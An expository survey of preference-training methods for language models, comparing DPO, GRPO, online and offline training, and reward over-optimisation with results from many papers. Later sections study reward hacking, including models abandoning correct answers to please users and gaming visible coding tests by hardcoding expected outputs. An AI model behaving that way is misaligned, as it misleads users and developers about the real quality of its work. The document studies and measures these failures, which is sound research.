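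The score margin between two outputs doesn't measure how they differ. If the chosen answer is more accurate but also longer and more cheerful, the policy may learn all three traits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues address this with CLAIR, a way of making pairs in which the model writes an answer and a stronger model improves it with small changes. The revision becomes the chosen output and the original the rejected one, without a score to check that the revision is better. A scoring function could be used to remove revisions that made the answer worse.

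They compared four ways of making pairs on the same 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4-turbo as judge, reviser or writer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
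| Two answers by the model itself, judged | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Two answers by other models, judged | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The model's answer and a revision of it (CLAIR) | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| The model's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

In the last two rows, the same strong model wrote the chosen outputs, but its fresh answers did far more harm than its revisions. The revisions shared 43 percent of their tokens with the originals and the fresh answers only 24 percent, so the fresh answers differed in many ways unrelated to quality. The second row also fits the argument for APO-down, because models weaker than Llama wrote about 80 percent of its chosen outputs.

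DPO did badly even on the revisions. Small revisions may make displacement more likely, because two similar outputs depend on many of the same weights. A developer who makes pairs more alike therefore probably needs a loss, such as APO-zero, that controls whether the chosen output's probability rises or falls.

The best CLAIR model gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, which closed 45 percent of the gap with GPT-4-turbo, but the researchers chose it from 18 checkpoints by its score on that same test. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, CLAIR with APO-zero still had the highest average gain, 4.4 points, though DPO on the same pairs now gained 2.8. On AlpacaEval, training on the model's own answers with APO-down gave the largest gain.

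### Prompts the model already handles well

DPO can also change a policy that needed no improvement. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference policy already writes A 73 percent of the time. If the aim is to reflect the spread of opinion, this policy is ideal. But with β = 1, DPO increases the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B from 1 to 2, and the trained policy writes A 88 percent of the time.

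Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for DPO, IPO and a wide family of similar losses. Under mild assumptions, if training brings the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was already right. They propose losses called EXPO, which have no implicit reward, and prove that these can improve the policy on the first kind of prompt without changing it on the second.

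Reinforcement learning on the score has the same property, since its exact solution also multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. The result is therefore a criticism of the objective that both training methods share. It matters much more to a developer who wants answers to appear in proportion to people's preferences than to one who wants the highest-scoring answer as often as possible.

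### The implicit reward as a scoring function

A policy trained with DPO could in principle replace the reward model, because its implicit reward gives a score for any output. Developers could use it to label new pairs without training another model. Sun and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 and found that implicit rewards usually generalise worse than explicit reward models to data unlike the training data.

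A likely explanation is that the implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over an output's own tokens, so learning that one wording is good does not necessarily raise the reward of a paraphrase. A scalar head instead computes the reward from an internal summary of the whole text, which may be similar for two paraphrases.

Log-probabilities alone are a weak guide too. When Haldar and colleagues used them to pick the best of five answers, the best version of their smallest model picked the same answer as the reward model 28.9 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. This measure leaves out the reference policy, so it isn't quite the implicit reward, and a model with only half a billion parameters ranks answers poorly in any case.

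The usual remedy is to fit an explicit reward model and use it to label or score the new outputs, which reward distillation, REBEL and InfoNCA all allow. The policy's own judgement can still serve as a check because it is sometimes right where the reward model is wrong, as in the example from Huang and colleagues.

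## Which of the two ways of training works better?

The fairest comparison uses the same alignment score for both ways of training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. They scored its answers with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. GRPO used the score as the reward, while DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as the chosen and rejected outputs.

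They also varied how fresh the answers were. In offline DPO, the model wrote all the answers before training began. In online DPO, as in GRPO, the current policy wrote new answers for every update. Two versions in between refreshed the copy of the model that writes the answers only every 5 or 10 updates. Two judges, GPT-4-1106 (a version of GPT-4 from 2023) and the later GPT-4o, then compared the results:

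| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0 | 54.3 |

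(The paper prints the two middle columns under each other's headings, as a later table in it makes clear.)

The freshness of the answers matters much more here than the way the score enters the loss. GRPO beats offline DPO by 75.2 to 53.2 percent on the first test, but the two methods differ in both respects. When both use fresh answers, DPO leads GRPO by 8 points on the first test and trails it by 4 on the last. Fresh answers alone add 30 points to DPO's result on the first test and at least 12 on each of the others.

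The researchers repeated the experiment on mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer, so training needs no learned score. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random wrong one. Accuracy on Math500, a standard test, rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 with offline DPO, 58.7 with online DPO and 58.1 with GRPO. Refreshing the model that writes the answers only every 100 updates gave 58.9 percent, so the delay did not reduce accuracy. On chat, the same delay made training too unstable to use, but a delay of 5 or 10 updates usually did little harm. A delay is useful because it lets many machines write answers in parallel while training continues.

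The small differences between online DPO and GRPO are harder to interpret because the two methods used different weights for the KL penalty and every run started from the same model. In mathematics, neither pairing every correct answer with every wrong one nor adding GRPO's loss to DPO's made much difference.

### How much depends on the judges?

In the chat tests, a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, guided the training, and other language models judged the results. The reward model and the judges may favor similar responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also used Athene-RM-8B to choose which checkpoint of each run to test, after correcting its scores for length.

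One comparison suggests that the chat results overstate the improvement. With GPT-4o as judge, the model trained by online DPO won 62.8 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters, won 43.5 percent. But the larger model solved 67.2 percent of Math500, and the smaller one solved 35.0 percent, down from 47.4 percent before the chat training. The smaller model had probably learned, in part, to write in a style that language models rate highly. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the loss in mathematics, with 57.3 percent on Math500 and 65.6 percent on AlpacaEval.

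The ranking of the methods seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. In mathematics, where no model acts as judge, both online methods still beat offline DPO, but only by about 5 points.

### When should the two ways agree exactly?

In theory, fresh samples should make no difference. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned score produce the same policy under these conditions:

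- Both start from the same preference pairs and the same reference policy.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- The scoring function and the policy can express the same set of scores, so that every possible score is the implicit reward of some policy and vice versa.

The proof relies on the exact solution from the earlier sections, under which each score and its best policy have the same Bradley–Terry loss on any set of pairs. Finding the best-fitting score and then its best policy must therefore give the same result as finding the best-fitting policy directly. This is true no matter how few pairs there are or how poorly they represent what the policy might write.

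The result also makes sense because a score learned from human judgements can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements themselves. Using the score to label new outputs adds no new human opinions.

Real training violates some of these conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO's derivation assumes a search over all possible policies. A real network can represent only some of them. To find out what matters most, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The scoring function and the policy started from the same network and were trained on the same human comparisons. The researchers used the DPO loss with the same settings for offline and online training, so only the pairs differed. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and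 the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed the pair.

Online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o was the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less of the human data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. To check that this improvement wasn't just an effect of using GPT-4o as the judge, the researchers measured how well the policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The extra round improved this measure too, so offline DPO had evidently not extracted all the information in the comparisons.

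### Why do fresh samples help?

Researchers were already debating this gap in 2024. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed offline DPO and attributed part of the difference to the pairs not covering enough of what the policy might write. Tang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations and concluded that training on outputs from the current policy helps in itself.

Coverage matters. In the previous section's ibuprofen example, the training pair did nothing to stop a policy from writing the vague answer 84 percent of the time and the careful one 15 percent. But if that policy writes two new answers, there is a one in four chance that one is vague and the other careful. The careful one scores higher, so the next update moves probability back to it. In general, online training corrects the outputs that the policy has recently started to write.

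Reinforcement learning also estimates its KL penalty on the policy's own outputs, so the penalty covers whatever the policy learns to produce, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the outputs in its dataset. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) compares DPO with a similar method that adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh outputs. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this method had a KL divergence of 31, compared with 64 for DPO, but its win rate against human summaries was only slightly higher, at 49.1 percent compared with 47.3. Reinforcement learning on a learned score won 72.0 percent at a divergence of 25. Staying closer to the reference policy therefore explains little of the gap in quality, though it may still protect other abilities. *RL's Razor* reports that models forget more the further they move from their starting point, but it compares reinforcement learning with training on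 example answers, not with DPO.

Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation, that it is easier to learn to check an output than to write one. In a maze, for example, recognising a good route only requires learning that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy that produces one has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Writing text involves similar planning, because a policy has to give the first word a probability that takes account of everything that could follow, whereas a scalar head scores a finished text.

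If so, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good score but not a good policy. Fitting the score first narrows the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple score. Online training then uses fresh outputs to find such a policy. These outputs let the policy learn what the scoring function has already learned, though they contain no new information about people.

Several results support this account. A scoring function with a scalar head predicted held-out human choices better than one built from a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers used them for best-of-n selection with large n. Much smaller scoring functions picked summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that checking a summary is simpler than writing one.

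Swamy and colleagues then tried two tasks where checking an output should be no easier than writing one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training added about one percentage point. In the second, they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words of a reference summary that appear in the output in the right order. A scoring function can apply this measure only if it has the reference summary, and a policy that had the reference could copy it. Online training did not improve results on this task. A second pass of offline DPO improved them slightly, so the models had not reached their limit.

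These tests also fit a simpler explanation. The scoring function's labels in the ROUGE-L test may have been poor, because a scoring function can hardly learn thousands of reference summaries from pairs of outputs. Under either explanation, online training helps when the learned score is more accurate than the policy's implicit reward.

The researchers tested other explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, though more fresh samples should have helped if they only made the optimum easier to find. The advantage also remained when all the training pairs came from a single policy, so it did not depend on human comparisons that covered outputs from many different models.

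In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) provide more evidence that the condition about equal sets of scores fails in practice. They flipped preference labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn. A policy trained as an implicit reward memorised the labels completely, but a scoring function with a scalar head on the same network did no better than chance. The policy can fit many more patterns, including meaningless ones, so it needs more data to find the right one.

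*Beyond RLHF* shows how this affects the error of the trained policy. Suppose that there are |Π| possible policies, |R| possible scoring functions and n preference pairs. Let C measure poor coverage, so that an average squared error in the score on the training outputs could be up to C times as large on the ideal policy's outputs. Leaving out constants and using the same C for both methods, the bounds on the error are:

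- training on pairs, as in DPO: C · ln|Π| / n
- reinforcement learning on a learned score: (ln|Π| + C · ln|R|) / n

If C is 20, ln|Π| is 100 and ln|R| is 10, the first bound is 2,000/n and the second is 300/n. The second is smaller because reinforcement learning uses the collected pairs only to fit the score, so poor coverage multiplies only the smaller term, ln|R|. But these are upper bounds, and the method with the smaller bound could still have the larger error. The proof also assumes that people choose outputs according to their probabilities under an ideal policy, and it adds a bonus for varied outputs that ordinary reinforcement learning on a score lacks.

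### When does offline training make sense?

The online advantage doesn't appear on every task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent and DPO 49.1, but at half a billion, DPO scored slightly higher, 34.0 to 32.5. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on harder problems from another dataset, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li did no online training at seven billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the advantage lasts as models grow.

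Offline training also uses fewer computing resources and is simpler to run. The policy generates its outputs once, and the developer can reuse them in many experiments. Each DPO update uses two outputs per prompt, so it takes less memory than a GRPO update on a larger group.

Stability is a weaker reason to prefer either method. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge until they changed an optimiser setting. Online reinforcement learning can also fail badly. In Li's study, two other versions of GRPO reached only 39.6 and 5.2 percent on GSM8K with 1.5-billion-parameter models.

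Training time and expense matter most when each output takes a long time to produce. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for research tasks that require it to search the web repeatedly before answering. They first tried GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter model. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked exceeding the search provider's limits.

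They then trained OffSeeker, based on Qwen3-8B, entirely offline. The model first learned from 33,000 examples of completed research tasks. It then attempted each task in a set several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst produced about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO, which improved the results on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

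OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. That is a good result for the cheaper method, but the two agents learned from different data. Another comparison in the paper favours online training. Reinforcement learning improved WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points on four benchmarks, well above OffSeeker's gains from DPO. It changed the results of a third agent, DeepDive-9B, by −0.6 to +3.0 points. Swamy and colleagues predicted that online training would help more on long tasks that need planning, and these results neither confirm nor refute that.

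OffSeeker's search cost of zero also excludes the cost of making the data. The paper prices searches at $1 per thousand, and its tasks take about 11 tool calls each. If every call were a search, 33,000 examples would cost about $370, not counting discarded attempts or fees for the models that generated the data. The saving comes mainly from reusing the data.

### Can distillation close the gap?

If a separate scoring function learns preferences more accurately, offline training can use it without sampling new outputs. Preference distillation fits a scoring function to the pairs and then trains the policy to match the function's predicted probabilities, as the probability version of reward-aware preference optimization does. Zhang and colleagues mix these probabilities with DPO's usual target of 100 percent. If the scoring function gives the chosen output a 73 percent chance of being preferred,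 equal weights make the target 86.5 percent.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences, both to label the data and to judge the results. The comparison included three rounds of DPO on fresh outputs, labelled by a scoring function learned from the same data. The researchers also repeated the experiment after flipping some of the labels. These are the average win rates against the starting model and the chosen answers in the dataset:

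| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Preference distillation | DPO in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, distillation closed half of the gap. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for the three rounds. On larger models trained with public data, the gain over DPO on AlpacaEval was smaller, at 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

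*Beyond RLHF* reports a better result for its own version of distillation. On Reddit summaries, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 73.8 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the 72.0 percent for reinforcement learning. But this version adds a KL penalty, which requires outputs from the current policy, so the training isn't purely offline.

Online training depends heavily on the score, as the results with flipped labels show. Each round treated the scoring function's choices as certain, so its mistakes went straight into the next set of pairs. With 45 percent of labels flipped, the final policy won only 16.8 percent of comparisons with its starting model. Distillation did better because when the score is uncertain, the probabilities are near one half and hardly change the policy. A developer with unreliable preference data may therefore be better off training offline.

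## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the score?

Training on a learned score usually improves a model's outputs at first. If training goes on too long, or the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is too weak, the score keeps rising while quality stops improving or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They call the learned score the proxy score because it stands in for what people want. In experiments, they compare it with a gold score, a better measure that represents people's true preferences.

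### A rare output takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A prompt has three possible outputs. Each has a true quality and a spurious score, which measures some feature that annotators happened to reward but that has nothing to do with quality. The learned score is 60 percent quality and 40 percent spurious score:

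| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Learned score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Outputs 1 and 2 make up 98 percent of what the reference policy writes, and the learned score ranks them correctly. The score is wrong only about output 3, which is the worst of the three but scores highest. A developer who tested the score on pairs of different outputs from the reference policy would find that the better one scores higher 92 percent of the time.

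This is the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective at several values of β, from weak optimisation to strong:

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
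| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

At first, most of the probability that leaves output 2 goes to output 1, and quality rises. Once output 2 has almost disappeared, the policy can raise its score only by replacing output 1 with output 3, which scores 0.02 higher but is far worse. As β falls from 0.03 to 0.005, the average score rises by about 0.01 and average quality falls by 0.31, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was still slowly improving.

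Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, a score must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation produces, which may be quite unlike those in the score's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compressing many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can then score the same, and the fabricated one may be easier to write. In practice, policies often exploit simple features such as length and flattery.

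### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic measurements come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model to provide a gold score in place of human judgements. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and kept a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO without a KL penalty.

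The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and the gain starts to fall sooner when b is larger. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, where d is 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25, and returns to zero at a divergence of 25. In the best-of-n formula, the gain always returns to zero at four times the divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

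Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare the two. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) calculate the highest average score that any policy could reach at a given divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task,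 best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings, which means that much of their divergence did not raise the score.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO over-optimises too, even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that ignores a pair once the gap between its outputs is wide enough. They tried seven values of β at each of three model sizes and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

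With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, which sets a fixed target for the gap, declined less than the other two, and with 6.9 billion parameters it declined little or not at all. Models with one billion parameters got worse almost immediately. Policy size probably matters more here than in the OpenAI experiments because a policy trained with DPO is also its own scoring function, so a smaller policy produces a cruder score.

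The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when the win rate replaced the gold score, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the training pairs constrain the policy. Probability can shift to outputs that nobody has judged, as it did to the vague answer in the earlier ibuprofen example. The usual training statistics did not show when the decline began. At any one model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate, and the likelihood of the chosen outputs fell while the win rate was still rising. A developer who uses DPO therefore has to test intermediate checkpoints with an outside judge.

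### More comparisons help slowly

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the largest gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

The formula comes from a simple model. The gold scores of all possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs relevant, and the reference policy chooses among them without regard to quality. Two limits then apply:

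- Raising the average of a normal distribution by g takes a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), so a budget of K buys a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln m).

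Together these give

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this upper bound by choosing the comparisons well. Comparing each pair among about √(2M) outputs once uses the M comparisons and ranks the whole set. For large budgets, this guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound.

Because the logarithm grows so slowly, extra data soon bring small returns. Ignoring p and the other constants, the data-limited gain grows like this:

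| Comparisons | ln M | Gain relative to 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 1.13 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 1.36 |

A hundred times as many comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the gain by about a quarter.

To test the formula, the researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and the labels. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score that any n achieved. They also approximated the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective by reweighting the same answers.

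For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score. A line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, one in √M 80.3 percent and one in M 57.1 percent. The results therefore rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold ranking, ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better.

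The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the increase of a quarter comes from the theoretical bound and may not match the measured curves. The researchers didn't train a policy in these experiments, and they again used a reward model in place of people. The gold scores weren't normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, so the good fit is more impressive but partly unexplained.

The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why quality falls after reaching it. In the proof, the proxy gives each output its expected gold score given the data, so an output that no comparison covers gets the average score. Optimising such a proxy yields, on average, the gold score it predicts. Quality falls when a real proxy gives high scores to outputs that its data provide little information about.

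### When must optimisation fail?

Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), looked for proxies that are safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues note that this condition is very restrictive. Except in trivial cases, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

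Even when the learned score ranks every output correctly, a policy with a higher average score can have a lower average true value. Suppose the true values of the careful, vague and dismissive answers about ibuprofen are 2, 1 and 0, while the learned scores are 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that writes the careful answer 60 percent of the time and the dismissive one 40 percent averages 1.2 on both measures. A policy that always writes the vague answer has a higher average score, 1.5, but a lower average true value, 1.

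Ordinary training wouldn't make that switch if it found the exact solution at each strength. A smaller β moves probability from lower-scoring outputs to higher-scoring ones, and if the score ranks outputs correctly, every such move is an improvement. Gans proves that training helps when the score equals true quality, and the same argument applies to any score that ranks outputs correctly. Unhackability is therefore stricter than developers need, because it covers every pair of policies, including many that training would never produce.

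Random errors alone do not necessarily make quality fall either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, outputs that score one point higher on the proxy score half a point higher on the gold score on average. Under stronger optimisation, quality therefore rises less than the proxy score, but it never falls. The fall in their experiments must therefore have come from a different kind of noise, or from errors related to the outputs.

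*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². One output in a trillion then has an error above a million points. A policy that writes such outputs once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.02. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.2 points.

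The policy in this example is no better than the reference policy, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are the same as before. A KL penalty of any strength fails to prevent this, since the policy can gain the extra score while diverging very little from the reference. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent of quality and have light tails, weakening the penalty keeps improving the true result. The open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so for those models, errors that depend on the output, like the one on Gans's third output, seem the more likely danger.

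Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula that covers such errors. The change in average gold score equals the covariance between an output's gold score and the factor by which training multiplies its probability, taken across the reference policy's outputs. In Gans's example, this covariance is 0.08 at β = 0.1, so quality rises. At β = 0.005, training multiplies the worst output's probability the most, the covariance is −0.19, and quality falls. The score's correlation with quality under the reference policy is 0.88 in both cases.

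Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), build their definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. A proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, but optimising it produces a policy that does worse than the reference policy. If the correlation is ρ, and each gain is in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ.

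Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is calculated by taking the ratio of each output's new probability to its reference probability, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the reference policy's outputs. In Gans's example, χ² is 0.36 at β = 0.1. The formula guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.06, and the actual rise is 0.08. At β = 0.005, χ² is 23. The formula allows quality to fall by as much as 0.20, and the actual fall is 0.19.

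Between those two settings, the KL divergence grows about twelvefold and the chi-squared (χ²) divergence more than sixtyfold. The χ² divergence increases much more sharply when a rare output becomes common, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising it instead of the KL divergence.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Several remedies appear side by side in a comparison by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measures how often it games visible coding tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

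| | Gives in to the user | Helpfulness | Games the coding tests | Passes hidden coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
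| PPO with an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both kinds of exploitation by about 13 points, but it also lowered helpfulness by 9 points and reduced some coding ability. This is to be expected if the penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. In their own experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

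If a limit mostly determines when to stop, the developer has to know where to set it. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, ten times as much data raises the recommended budget by only 2.3.

The rule is hard to use as an exact number because it depends on p, the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt, which is a modelling construct that can't be looked up for a real dataset. The experiments also hardly test the rule. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8, while ln M is 12.6 for the largest dataset, so unless p is small, selection could not have used up the recommended budget. PPO and GRPO also use divergence less efficiently than best-of-n, so they achieve less within the same budget. For now, the rule is most useful as a reason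 to expect that a much larger dataset would allow only a little more optimisation.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so their individual errors partly cancel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of reward models n grows, the result of training on the average approaches the result of training on the reward models' expected score, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If the reward models are right on average, the policy approaches the one that training on the gold score would have produced.

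Reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, which averaging their scores can't remove. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in 2023 and called it herding. In the comparison above, the ensemble reduced exploitation slightly more than the KL penalty did, but the model still gave in to users half the time.

A pessimistic method uses the reward models' disagreement as well as their average score. Suppose three models score Gans's third output at 0.94, 0.64 and 0.34, and his first at 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60. The third output is bad but has the higher average, 0.64 to 0.62. A method that compares each output's lowest score would choose the first, which is good, by 0.60 to 0.34. The third output loses because the models were trained on few outputs like it and disagree about its score.

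Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting score can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of it succeeds, provided that the data cover a good policy well enough. But pessimism also penalises excellent but unfamiliar answers, and it doesn't help when all the models overrate the same output. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also treats the score as uncertain. It considers alternative scores close to the learned one and judges a policy by its regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible result under each alternative. Judging by regret is less cautious than judging by the lowest score, because a policy that passes up a large improvement also incurs regret.

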